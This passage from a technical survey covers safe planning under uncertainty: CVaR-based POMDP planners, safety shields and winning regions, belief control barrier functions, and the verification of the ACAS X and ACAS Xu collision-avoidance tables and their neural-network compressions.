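The methods so far all compare an average or a probability with a limit. Another approach changes how the planner weighs bad outcomes. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases:

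$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \inf_w \Big\{ w + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(X-w,\,0)\big] \Big\}.$$

If a belief gives a 3% probability to a hazard with a cost of 100, and every other state has zero cost, the expected cost is 3. With $\alpha$ = 0.1, the CVaR is the average cost over the worst 10% of cases. The hazard accounts for 3% and the other 7% have zero cost, so the CVaR is 30.

Planners can apply conditional value at risk (CVaR) in several places. Applying it to the total cost of a run captures what most people mean by a bad outcome, but the planner then has to track the entire distribution of totals, which is usually intractable. Iterated CVaR applies the measure again at each step to the beliefs that may come next. Its error bound can grow by a factor of $1/\alpha$ per step, or 100,000 over five steps at $\alpha$ = 0.1. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate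 Cost* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) proposes applying CVaR only to the immediate cost under the current belief and adding up the results as usual. The error bound then includes the factor of $1/\alpha$ only once, however long the plan. A programmer can also keep an existing planner and change only its cost function.

They tested the idea on four tasks with 500 runs for each planner, using $\alpha$ = 0.1. The table shows the average number of dangerous events per run for POMCPOW and two risk-averse versions of it:

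| Task | POMCPOW | Iterated CVaR | CVaR of the immediate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightDark, obstacle hits | 2.28 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Pushing an object, collisions | 2.79 | 2.18 | 1.66 |
| Laser tag, steps in danger areas | 4.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Pac-Man, ghost collisions | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

The laser-tag task is the clearest example of an average hiding risk. A step in a danger area earned 10 with probability 0.9 and lost 90 with probability 0.1, so its expected reward was zero and ordinary POMCPOW's objective did not penalize it. Both risk-averse versions almost never entered these areas. In the pushing task, where the robot had to move an object past an obstacle, the new method reached the goal in only 33% of runs, compared with 64% for POMCPOW and 71% for iterated CVaR. Pariente and Indelman attribute this to the choice of $\alpha$, since a larger value would allow more collisions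 in return for more successes.

When a cost has only two possible values, CVaR is closely related to a penalty. With $\alpha$ = 0.1, it is the same as multiplying the penalty by ten for any hazard with a probability below $\alpha$. Above $\alpha$ it stops rising, so a robot that has to take a 10% or a 90% risk incurs the same cost for that step either way. Because the method sets no limit, it doesn't guarantee any particular probability of failure.

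The experiments used 200 particles, far fewer than the proven error bounds require. For a ten-step horizon and 95% confidence, the theorem applies only with about 7,900 particles or more, even in the most favourable case, where sampling from the particle distribution is as good as sampling from the true belief. With 7,900 particles, the error bound is as large as the greatest possible difference between two plans, and reducing it to a tenth of that takes almost a million particles. Pariente and Indelman describe the theoretical requirement as conservative.

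They also caution that measuring risk at each step can understate the risk of a whole run when bad outcomes tend to occur together. A hazard that no particle represents has no effect on the risk measure, however small $\alpha$ is.

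## Can a separate safety check restore the guarantee?

A shield checks each action before the robot takes it and blocks any that could make a safety requirement impossible to meet. The planner can then be approximate. It may misjudge values or stop its search early, but it can choose only actions that pass the check. The guarantee depends on the shield, which has to account for every state the robot might be in.

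### Computing a winning region

*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) studies requirements that a robot reach a goal with probability one and never enter forbidden states. Whether some policy can meet such a requirement depends only on the belief support, so the winning region is a set of supports.

One could compute the region directly by treating every support as a state in a new, fully observed problem, but there can be too many supports to enumerate. A model used by Junges and colleagues, in which a robot collects rocks, has 816 states but about $8 \times 10^{25}$ supports. They instead use a logic solver to look for simple rules that choose an action from the latest observation alone. When the solver finds a rule that meets the requirement from some supports, the algorithm adds those supports to the region. It then also treats them as goals,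 because a robot that reaches one of them can switch to a rule that works from there.

A small maze illustrates this. Three short passages lead south from a corridor. The goal is at the end of the middle passage, and the ends of the outer two are forbidden. Halfway down, all three passages look the same. A robot halfway down an outer passage has to go north, but in the middle passage it has to go south, so no rule based only on the latest observation works for the whole trip. The solver first finds a rule that works from the two ends of the corridor. In the next round, the robot only has to reach the corridor, which it can do by going north.

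Every round produces a valid winning region, so a user can stop the algorithm at any time. It may overlook some winning supports, which restricts the robot more than necessary but doesn't endanger it. In the original tests, with a 15-minute limit, the algorithm finished on all 12 models, including one with 13,021 states and about $3 \times 10^{17}$ supports, while the direct method finished on three.

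In a support $B$, the shield allows an action only if every support that could come next is in the winning region. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the next support is

$$B' = \{\, s' : Z(s',a,o) > 0 \text{ and } T(s,a,s') > 0 \text{ for some } s \in B \,\}.$$

This calculation uses no probabilities, so *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) can apply it to agents that are still learning and don't know the probabilities.

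The shield by itself keeps the robot in the winning region but doesn't ensure that it reaches its goal, because the robot could go back and forth within the region forever. Junges and colleagues prove that a shielded robot also reaches the goal with probability one if it keeps trying every allowed action in the supports it keeps returning to. A robot that picks allowed actions at random meets this condition, but one that always takes the action with the highest estimated value may not.

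### A robot that overshoots

*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) adds shields to POMCP. In its example, a robot crosses a six-by-six grid with a slippery floor. Each move takes it one cell with probability 0.8 and two cells with probability 0.2. The robot starts in the top left corner, and an obstacle occupies the fifth cell of the top row.

After one move east, the robot can't determine from its noisy sensors whether it is in the second cell or the third. Another move east could take it to the third, fourth or fifth cell. The fifth holds the obstacle, so the resulting set of states is outside the winning region, and the shield blocks the move.

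Without a shield, POMCP gains little by avoiding the risk of a collision. Even from the third cell, the chance of hitting the obstacle is only 20%. The penalty is 5 for a collision and 1 for each step, so the risk adds no more to the average penalty than one extra step would, while the reward for reaching the goal is 1,000. In the run that Sheng and colleagues describe, the unshielded robot moves east again and hits the obstacle.

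One way to connect the shield to the planner is prior pruning, in which the planner checks every available action before it starts searching and removes the ones that fail. The search can still simulate unsafe actions at later steps, though, and these distort its value estimates. Another way is on-the-fly backtracking, in which the planner also checks each step inside each simulation and cuts off any branch that leaves the winning region.

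For larger models, Sheng and colleagues divide the map into rooms and compute a winning region for each, starting with the room that contains the goal. An exit from one room counts as a goal if it leads into the next room's winning region. This factored shield is quicker to compute, but it can miss safe routes that double back through an earlier room.

In the 2023 experiments, POMCP ran 40,000 simulations per step and started with 10,000 particles. The table gives averages over ten runs, with the factored shield in the last two columns:

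| Task | States | Unsafe states entered, no shield | Return, no shield | Return, prior pruning | Return, on-the-fly backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, 6×6 | 37 | 1.0 | 978.9 | 921.7 | 968.7 |
| Obstacles, 8×8 | 65 | 2.0 | 972.0 | 962.9 | 979.8 |
| Obstacles, 9×9 | 82 | 1.9 | 974.0 | 939.3 | 964.0 |
| Refuelling, 6×6 | 272 | 20.4 | 861.4 | 912.8 | 917.8 |
| Refuelling, 9×9 | 470 | 40.0 | 741.9 | −259.6 | 760.8 |
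| Refuelling, 12×12 | 1,081 | 192.1 | −199.0 | −248.4 | 933.6 |
| Rock samples, 6×6 | 4,157 | 0.7 | 1,001.1 | 840.6 | 1,062.3 |
| Rock samples, 8×8 | 37,000 | 0.5 | 1,013.3 | 406.6 | 1,091.5 |
| Rock samples, 9×9 | 1.2 million | 1.9 | 1,008.0 | −119.0 | 540.4 |

No shielded run entered an unsafe state. Planning took at most about 1.5 seconds per step with or without the factored shield. A shield for the whole model was harder to compute, and the computation exceeded the one-hour limit on the largest refuelling task, which has only 1,081 states, and on the two largest rock-sampling tasks.

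A shield can sharply reduce the return. On the 9×9 refuelling task, prior pruning with either kind of shield reduced POMCP's return from 741.9 to about −260. Arriving earns 1,000, so a return that low suggests the robot stayed safe but rarely or never arrived. Sheng and colleagues explain that prior pruning considers safety only at the current step, so it can favour actions that lead to lower returns later. On-the-fly backtracking with the whole-model shield earned 904.5 on the same task, more than POMCP without a shield.

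The unshielded planner is a weak baseline because its penalties were small. In the refuelling tasks, a robot with an empty battery receives a penalty of only 1 for each idle step. Each of those steps probably counts as another unsafe state, which would explain the average of 192.1. A larger penalty might have prevented many of these failures without a shield.

Ten safe runs on one task are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%. If all 300 shielded runs across all tasks and methods had the same failure rate, it would probably be below 1%. The runs are good evidence that shielding helps, but the requirement was a failure probability of zero, which only a proof can establish.

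### When the particles leave out a state

The proof has a gap because the shield in these experiments checks POMCP's particles, not the true support. Sheng and colleagues concede that the particles may omit an unsafe state, so the check can pass when it should fail. They argue that a large enough set of particles can still provide a guarantee, but with any finite set it holds only with high probability.

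A missing particle can make the shield allow an unsafe action, but it never makes the shield block a safe one, because every subset of a winning support is also winning.

If every particle on the slippery grid is in the second cell, a move east leads to the third or fourth cell in every simulation, and the shield may allow it. But if the robot is actually in the third cell, it has a 20% chance of hitting the obstacle.

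Even with particles in the right cell, the check can miss the overshoot, because it draws next states from a simulator instead of listing all of them. If each move has a 20% chance of overshooting and the planner simulates one move for each of ten particles in the third cell, there is an 11% chance that none overshoots. With thousands of particles there, the planner would almost certainly sample an overshoot, but it could easily miss a transition with a probability of one in 10,000.

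Sheng and colleagues describe on-the-fly backtracking as safe without repeating this caveat. They argue that the planner has tried the chosen action in simulation and the shield has allowed it. But the shield has again checked only the states that the simulations produced. Tens of thousands of simulations are more likely to reveal a rare transition than a single pass through the particles, but they all start from the same particles, so they can't restore a missing state.

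Tracking the support exactly closes the gap. The robot starts with the set of all possible initial states and applies the formula for $B'$ after each action and observation, using the model's full list of transitions. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) describes such a state estimator, which uses the history but no probabilities. POMCP can still use its particles to estimate reward while the shield uses the exact support.

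For the largest rock-sampling task, one exact update of the support would involve at most the model's 18 million transitions, which a computer can process once per real step. But the designer has to supply a complete list of what can happen, whereas POMCP needs only a simulator. Exact tracking also exposes some errors in that list, because the exact support can become empty only if the model is wrong. POMCP can run out of particles just because it had too few.

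### Goals that extend over time

Zhou and colleagues build exact supports into the search itself. Their May 2026 planner handles goals written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "return to the charger infinitely often and never enter a trap". POMCP maximises rewards, so a designer first has to turn the requirement into a reward.

One existing method finds the states from which the agent could meet the requirement forever if it could see which state it was in, and gives a reward of 1 for reaching them. This fails in Zhou and colleagues' example, where one action leads to a pair of states that look the same but need different actions, and another leads to a pair where the same action works from both. Both actions earn a reward of 1, so the reward gives POMCP no basis for choosing the second. More simulations wouldn't help, because they would only estimate the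 same misleading reward more accurately.

In a second example, the agent must visit either of two target states infinitely often and avoid two others. With the reward based on full observation, a point-based solver reported a success probability of 1 and stopped exploring when it reached the first target. Its policy never succeeded, because it lacked the action needed to leave that target safely.

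Zhou and colleagues replace this reward with one based on certified winning supports, from which a single policy meets the requirement with probability one. If the agent's whole support is winning, the reward is 1. Otherwise the support may contain smaller winning supports, and the reward is the probability of the likeliest one:

$$\hat R(b) = \max_{\Theta \in K_b} b(\Theta),$$

where $K_b$ contains the certified winning supports inside the support of $b$, and $b(\Theta)$ is the total probability of the states in $\Theta$.

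Suppose the agent is in one of four states, with probabilities 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4. One policy is guaranteed to succeed from either of the first two states, another is guaranteed to succeed from the fourth, and no policy is guaranteed to succeed from the third. The reward for committing to the first policy is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Adding the fourth state's probability would give 0.9, but the agent can't follow both policies at once. The first policy succeeds with probability at least 0.5, so the reward is a lower bound on the probability of success the agent can achieve.

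The agent can wait before committing to a policy, because the planner includes "commit to this policy" among the actions it searches over and compares it with actions that gather more evidence. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, committing at once succeeds with a probability of at least 0.1, and taking one more action first raises that to 0.73.

Each node in the search tree stores its exact support, computed from the history, so a missing particle can't make a losing support look like a winning one. The probabilities are still estimates. On the example with two targets, the method found a policy that succeeds 80% of the time, and the estimate from the particles in the reported run was 79.2%. In another run it might have been above 80%, so the estimate is a lower bound only up to sampling error.

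Success here also means both staying safe and finishing the task. In the same example, the agent's last move before committing takes it into a forbidden state with probability 0.2. A planner that maximises the probability of success will choose this move if no alternative gives a higher probability. A designer who can't accept that risk would need to enforce avoidance of forbidden states separately, with a shield.

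The bounds can be much too low. On a 120-by-120 grid with traps to avoid, the planner found a success probability of 0.058 for visiting a target infinitely often and 0.000 for visiting it at least once. The second goal is easier, so its true probability must be at least as high as the first. Zhou and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the search, since their encoding of the easier goal produces a larger model that needs more simulations. On a 10-by-10 grid, the discrepancy was smaller, with probabilities of 0.726 and 0.689.

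### Protecting most of the belief

Requiring certainty sometimes makes a shield unusable. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) tested a support-based shield on four benchmarks. On a refuelling task there were too many supports to compute the shield, and on TaxiNet, an aircraft-taxiing problem, no support was winning. The paper proposes a shield that accepts a limited risk. This shield keeps an outer boundary around all the beliefs consistent with the sensor's uncertain error rates, and allows an action only if the worst belief inside the boundary passes a threshold. A version that needs less computation tracks 500 sampled beliefs, which can leave out the worst one just as particles can leave out a state.

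Designers may also care about safety only over a limited period. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) notes that earlier shields for POMDPs cover only almost-sure properties over unlimited time, and argues for probabilistic guarantees over a finite horizon.

*Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) provides a separate safety check for robots that move continuously. The check builds on barrier functions, a standard tool in control theory. A barrier function is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For example, if a robot must not go beyond position 10 on a line, the function can be 10 minus the robot's position. The controller limits how quickly this value may fall as it approaches zero, so the robot never crosses the boundary.

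That works when the robot knows its position. When it has only particles, Vahs and colleagues use conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a sample into a bound on the next draw. Suppose the robot has 99 particles drawn independently from its true belief, and ranks them from safest to least safe by how close each comes to the unsafe area. The true state is like a hundredth draw from the same distribution, so it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. With probability at least 95%, it is at least as safe as the particle in 95th place. If the controller keeps the 95 safest particles out of the unsafe area, the robot is therefore safe with probability at least 95%.

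With $N$ particles and a permitted risk of $\delta$, the controller has to protect the safest

$$p = \lceil (N+1)(1-\delta) \rceil .$$

The method needs at least $(1-\delta)/\delta$ particles, which is 99 for a risk of 1% and 999,999 for a risk of one in a million. It makes no assumption about the shape of the belief. A hazard that the particles miss by chance doesn't break the guarantee, because the permitted risk includes the chance of such a miss.

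The resulting safety filter, called a belief control barrier function, takes the movement that another controller proposes and changes it as little as possible to keep the $p$ particles safe. It uses each particle's closest approach to the unsafe area since the last measurement, so the guarantee covers the whole interval between two measurements, not just its end.

Over $M$ intervals, the guaranteed probability of safety falls to $(1-\delta)^M$. With five measurements per second, a ten-second run has 50 intervals, so a limit of $\delta = 1\%$ per interval guarantees only a 60.5% probability of safety over the whole run. To guarantee 99% over the run, the limit per interval must be about 0.02%, which requires at least 4,975 particles. The formula Vahs and colleagues print for this conversion appears to contain a misprint, since it would give 8.8% per interval.

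The guarantee also rests on three assumptions. The particles must be independent draws from the true belief, which is only approximately true of a real particle filter and false of one that has lost a possible state. The safety check must be able to find a movement that keeps all the protected particles safe. And a new measurement must never turn an acceptable belief into an unacceptable one, as an alarm would if it suddenly made the unprotected particles the most likely. Vahs and colleagues say they never observed this last problem in their tests.

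Their full system has two other parts. One steers towards the goal as if the average of the particles were the true position, and the other moves the robot to places where it can reduce its uncertainty. They tested it on two simulated tasks, with 100 runs each. In Lightdark, a robot on a line gets its best position readings right at the edge of the unsafe area. In Antenna, a robot on a plane can measure only its distance from an antenna. A run succeeds if the robot reaches the goal and stays safe throughout:

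| Controller | Lightdark, safe | Lightdark, successful | Antenna, safe | Antenna, successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 100% | 99% | 98% | 95% |
| Without the safety filter | 3% | 3% | 41% | 40% |
| Without information gathering | 100% | 51% | 98% | 5% |
| CPOMCPOW | 86% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| CPFT-DPW | 79% | 56% | 99% | 0% |

The last two rows are tree-search planners with cost limits, planning in steps of 0.1 seconds. With one-second steps, CPFT-DPW reached the Lightdark goal in 90% of runs instead of 66%, but it stayed safe in only 35%. Longer steps let a planner plan further ahead but make it slower to react. Vahs and colleagues avoid this trade-off by running the safety filter separately and more often. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the tree-search planners limit an average cost based on distance from the unsafe area rather than limiting the probability of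 entering it.

The formal guarantee can be weak, as a third task shows. A robot could locate itself only by bumping into walls. It did not move under a 1% limit, so Vahs and colleagues raised the limit to 10% per interval. Over 50 intervals, that guarantees only a 0.5% chance of staying safe. The robot stayed safe in 87% to 97% of runs, depending on the settings, so nearly all the evidence for its safety comes from the simulations.

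The filter can also keep the robot from reaching its goal. In one run, the robot's particles split into separate groups, and the direct route to the goal would have taken many of them through the unsafe area, so the robot stood still until time ran out. Vahs and colleagues added a rule that sends the robot to gather information when its uncertainty stops falling. The rule solved the problem in that case, but there is no proof that it always will. They also ran the system on a floating platform that simulates a spacecraft with failed cameras. The platform used 8,000 particles and 50 safety checks per second, and it reached its goal by bumping into walls to find out where it was.

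### Checking the observations a plan leaves out

A full plan specifies what to do after every possible observation, which takes too long to compute for large problems. In *Online Partial Conditional Plan Synthesis for POMDPs with Safe-Reachability Objectives*, Wang, Chaudhuri and Kavraki (2018) instead compute partial plans that cover only some observations, and the robot replans if it gets one of the others. As in their point-based solver, the requirement limits the risk at every belief.

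The designer limits the probability that the robot will need to replan. If a two-step plan covers observations with a total probability of 95% at each step, the robot needs to replan with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975. The plan can fail only if the robot has to replan and can't find a new plan, so the failure probability is at most 9.75%. Calculating the actual failure probability would mean trying to plan for every uncovered observation, which is the work a partial plan is supposed to avoid.

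Before accepting a plan, the algorithm computes the updated belief for each observation the plan leaves out and checks that the probability of being unsafe is below the limit. If any observation fails this safety check, the algorithm rejects the plan. The check requires one belief update per omitted observation, which takes much less computation than planning for that observation, and it catches the rare alarm that a sampled search tree can overlook.

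The check covers the robot's position when the surprise occurs, but not what happens afterwards. A robot in a still kitchen can stop and remain safe without a plan, but a car in moving traffic may be safe at that instant and have no safe way to continue. A winning region rules this out because every support in it has at least one action that stays inside the region.

In the 2018 tests, a robot had to pick up a cup in a kitchen with up to seven obstacles in uncertain positions, a problem with more than 100 million states. With five obstacles, computing a full plan did not finish within the 30 minutes allowed, while computing a partial plan with a replanning limit of 10% took about nine minutes. The robot always succeeded, because it could back out of any dead end. When Wang and colleagues stopped it from moving north, it sometimes got stuck, but its failure rate was always below the replanning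 limit. With a replanning limit of 90%, it failed in at most 30% of runs.

They also tried both limits on a real robot that couldn't move north. With a limit of 90%, it saw no obstacle to the south, moved there, and was boxed in by two obstacles and a wall. It couldn't finish the task, but it didn't hit anything. With a limit of 10%, the plan covered that possibility, so the robot first went west to look for another way through and eventually picked up the can.

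## What happened when an aircraft collision-avoidance policy was compressed?

Aircraft collision avoidance is a rare case in which engineers have turned a planning model into code for real aircraft and several research groups have checked the result. Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which the US Federal Aviation Administration began developing in the 1970s. Its successor, ACAS X, bases its advice on a decision model, and engineers compressed the finished policy rather than the belief. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, an overview from a computing centre in Massachusetts, lists versions for airliners (Xa), large unmanned aircraft (Xu), small ones (sXu) and helicopters (Xr).

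### From decision model to lookup table

Noisy sensors, variable pilot behavior and unpredictable aircraft make collision avoidance hard, as Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos explain in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012). In *Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft using Markov Decision Processes*, Temizer, Kochenderfer and colleagues proposed a fully observed model for precise sensors and a POMDP for imprecise ones. ACAS X takes a middle course, in which its designers solve a fully observed model in advance and the system allows for sensor errors in flight.

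The model comes from *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011). *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) describes how it works. The model gives the probabilities that two aircraft will climb, descend or turn, with or without an advisory. A near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, carries a large penalty. Each advisory carries a small penalty because alerts disrupt pilots, so the optimal policy allows a little risk in return for fewer alerts.

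These probabilities are the first approximation. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer note that earlier work assumed pilots respond deterministically to every alert, and that safety can suffer when real pilots don't.

The second approximation is a grid. One version of the airliner system, run 13, uses 45 relative altitudes, 25 climb rates for each aircraft, 101 distances, 187 closing speeds, 37 angles and 33 states of previous advice. That makes about 648 billion combinations. Dynamic programming works backwards through the discretised model to find the expected score of each advisory. The designers split the table in two rather than store a separate entry for every combination. The smaller part has 698,819 points, one for each combination of distance, closing speed and angle, and the larger has about 38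 million. The system looks up the two in succession, which saves a great deal of memory but makes the advice depend on an estimate of horizontal timing.

Aircraft are rarely exactly at a grid point, so the system interpolates between the scores of neighbouring points. As a result, it can advise an action that is not the best at any of them. Suppose that climbing scores 0 and descending −10 at one point, the reverse holds at the next, and levelling off scores −3 at both. Halfway between them, climbing and descending both score −5 and levelling off still scores −3, so the system advises levelling off.

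The scores also assume exact knowledge of positions and speeds. In flight the system has only estimates, so it averages the scores over the possible states, as QMDP does. Finally, it adjusts the scores for factors outside the model, such as nearby ground or coordination with another equipped aircraft.

### Checking the table against continuous flight

Dynamic programming finds the best policy for the discretised model, but this guarantee does not extend to aircraft that move continuously. Jeannin and colleagues therefore built a separate model, which they extended in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016). For each advisory, they worked out a safe region, the set of positions and speeds from which every permitted way of following the advisory avoids a near collision.

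Take an aircraft that is climbing at rate $v$ when it receives advice to climb at $v_{lo}$ or faster. If the pilot responds at once with the minimum acceleration $a$, the height gained after $t$ seconds is

$$h_n(t) = \begin{cases} vt + \tfrac{a}{2}t^2 & \text{until the aircraft reaches } v_{lo},\\[2pt] v_{lo}\,t - \dfrac{(v_{lo}-v)^2}{2a} & \text{afterwards.}\end{cases}$$

Every other permitted path is at least this high. A level intruder that is $h$ feet above the aircraft and $r$ feet ahead, closing at speed $r_v$, is therefore safe if at every moment

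$$|r - r_v t| > 500 \quad\text{or}\quad h_n(t) - h > 100 .$$

Suppose the aircraft starts in level flight, the advice is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, and the minimum acceleration is a quarter of gravity. An intruder that starts 10,000 feet ahead and closes at 500 feet per second is within 500 feet horizontally between seconds 19 and 21. By second 19 the aircraft has climbed at least 436 feet, so the advice is safe if the intruder starts less than 336 feet above it.

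Jeannin and colleagues used a theorem prover, KeYmaera X, to check proofs about such regions, including versions with a delayed pilot response. Their assumptions are stricter than the original model's in some ways and looser in others. The original model averages over uncertain movements by both aircraft. The proofs assume that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, but they let the pilot receiving the advisory make the worst choice it allows. They also treat time and position as continuous, assume the system knows the state exactly, and give no reward for avoiding an alert.

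Both analyses then compared the regions with the table's advice at the grid points. A point counted as a counterexample if the table's advice failed the safety condition and some other advice met it. With a three-second pilot delay, the 2015 analysis found about 15 billion counterexamples, or 2.3% of all 648 billion points. The other 97.7% includes points where no advice met the condition, so it is not a safety rate. The 2016 analysis found a similar number of counterexamples but tested only the 196 billion points where the previous advice was "clear of conflict", so they made up nearly 8% of the points tested.

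Many of these points pose no real danger, because ACAS X often begins with mild advice and strengthens it later. When Jeannin and colleagues allowed for a follow-up advisory, they found between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. Even those need not lead to collisions, because the conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary.

A counterexample from 2015 shows that the table's advice can create a danger. An aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards an intruder that is 1,200 feet higher, 4,000 feet away and descending at the same rate. Without advice, the two would pass through the same altitude after 12 seconds, while still far apart horizontally, and would be more than 700 feet apart vertically by the time they were close. The table's advice is not to climb. If the pilot levels off at once and no further advice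 follows, the vertical gap is only 67 feet when the aircraft meet. Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to the table's inaccurate estimate of horizontal timing, and the development team began improving that part of the system.

In a case from 2016, both aircraft are descending, and the intruder is 300 feet higher, 1,500 feet away and descending faster. The table's advice is to maintain the descent. If the pilot takes five seconds to respond and another two to act on new advice, even the strongest follow-up advisory doesn't prevent a near collision. Advice to climb at the start would have prevented it.

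This comparison covered only grid points, not the interpolated scores between them, and it left out the adjustments that the system makes in flight.

*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) drops the assumption that the intruder flies straight and treats the encounter as a game in which the intruder may accelerate vertically by up to a limit $c$. The pilot knows the limit but not the intruder's actual acceleration. To guarantee a vertical acceleration of $a$ relative to the intruder, the pilot must accelerate at $a + c$. For example, if $a$ is a quarter of gravity and $c$ is an eighth, the pilot must accelerate at three eighths of gravity.

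They proved that this strategy avoids a near collision from the safe regions, even when a second advisory has to replace the first. Another of their models lets the intruder make limited turns, but does not combine these with follow-up advisories. The new guarantee is weaker in one respect, because it shows only that the pilot has some way to escape, whereas the earlier proofs cover every response the advisory permits.

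### Replacing a table with 45 networks

ACAS Xu can tell an unmanned aircraft to turn, using a horizontal table that scores five options: clear of conflict, or a left or right turn that is either weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second). *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that this table needed over 2 GB, which raised concerns about fitting it into certified aircraft hardware. Researchers first replaced it with one neural network, then with 45 smaller ones to speed up each lookup, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Together, the 45 networks need less than 3 MB.

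Each network has 300 hidden units. It computes an approximate cost for each option from the distance, two angles and two speeds, and the system picks the option with the lowest cost. A network's output is continuous, so the network can sometimes outperform the table between grid points. All 45 networks were early research prototypes, so their faults are not evidence of faults in operational aircraft.

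In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five of the networks with ACAS Xu tables. The networks agreed with the tables at 92% to 99% of points where the advice was "clear of conflict", but at only 57% to 70% of points where it was to turn. An overall accuracy figure can hide this difference. If 95% of points needed no turn, a network that agreed at 98% of those points and 60% of the rest would match the table at 96% of all points.

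Some of the disagreement may not come from compression. The networks cover nine values of the time variable and the tables ten, so the networks were probably trained on an earlier version of the tables. A weak left turn in place of a strong one also counts as a disagreement.

*A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller* distinguishes critical states, where the system must choose correctly at once, from states where it can still avoid the intruder at the next step whatever it does now. Wrong choices are most serious in critical states, and the agreement rates don't show how many of the mismatches occur in them.

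### What Reluplex proved

Testing at grid points can't rule out a bad output between them. Katz and colleagues used a program, Reluplex, to search a region of inputs for any that violates a stated property. If there is none, the property holds throughout the region, including between grid points.

Each hidden unit passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Once every unit is fixed in one of these two modes, the network is linear and the search is easy, but 300 units have $2^{300}$ combinations of modes. Reluplex first allows units to have outputs that don't match their inputs, then corrects these mismatches one at a time. It examines a unit's two modes separately only after several corrections of that unit have failed. Often it had to do this for only about a tenth of the units before the rest were settled.

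| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the cost of "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out for 4 |
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" never has the highest cost | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| Intruder close ahead and approaching: advise a turn | 42 | Proved for all |
| Intruder close ahead, slower and moving away: advise a turn | 42 | Proved for all |
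| Nearby intruder approaching from the left: advise a strong right turn | 1 | Proved |
| Distant intruder: advise "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 1 each | Proved |
| Nearby intruder after weak-right advice: switch to strong left | 1 | Proved |
| Large vertical separation: never advise a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| Large vertical separation after weak-left advice: repeat it or advise "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |

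The last violation was a real compression error. Reluplex found an input for which the network's advice was inconsistent with the table, confirming a mismatch also seen in simulations. Katz and colleagues reported that retraining would address it. They judged the 35 violations in the second row acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic, so a rounding error could in principle invalidate a proof.

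Finding one violating input doesn't show whether it is a rare exception or one of millions. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) estimates how common violations are. Its method repeatedly splits the input region so that each half contains about the same number of sampled violations, then keeps one half at random. When the remaining piece is small enough, the method counts its violations exactly and scales up the result. The lowest of 350 such estimates, each reduced slightly, serves as a lower bound that has less than a 1% chance of being too high.

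They report that the property in the second row fails in 34 of the 45 networks. For one network, violations make up between 2.35% and 5.22% of the region the property covers.

These percentages count every input in the region equally, however often it occurs in flight, so they are not collision rates. The region also describes very unusual encounters, in which the intruder is more than ten miles away and flying at no more than about 41 miles per hour, while the unmanned aircraft is flying faster than the speed of sound at sea level. A violation means the network rates "clear of conflict" as the worst option, so the likely result is an unnecessary turn.

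### Checking whole encounters

The properties proved with Reluplex don't rule out collisions either. A network can correctly advise a turn when an intruder is close ahead but advise it in the wrong direction. Whether the aircraft collide depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft move between them.

A closed-loop check follows the effects of the network's advice over successive steps. It takes a small block of possible states, finds all the advice the network could give there, and calculates where the aircraft could be at the next step. It repeats this until it has ruled out a collision or reached a block that may contain one. Julian and Kochenderfer (2021) applied this kind of analysis in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. The calculation usually includes some states that the aircraft can't reach, so it can prove safety, but any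 possible collision it finds needs a further check.

Cleaveland and colleagues object that the solvers used to verify networks need discrete, linear regions, while the relevant regions in ACAS X have curved boundaries. Bak and Tran state their conclusion about the prototype in the title of their 2022 paper, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS-Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*.

Hybrid designs keep the networks but use stored parts of the table wherever a network is known to be unreliable. These stored parts, called a safety net, reduce the memory savings. According to Boniol and colleagues, the networks for one previous advisory need about 0.5 MB, compared with 944 MB for the table. With a safety net they need at least 65 MB, an estimate made with one of the table's variables held fixed.

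### An exact copy of the decisions

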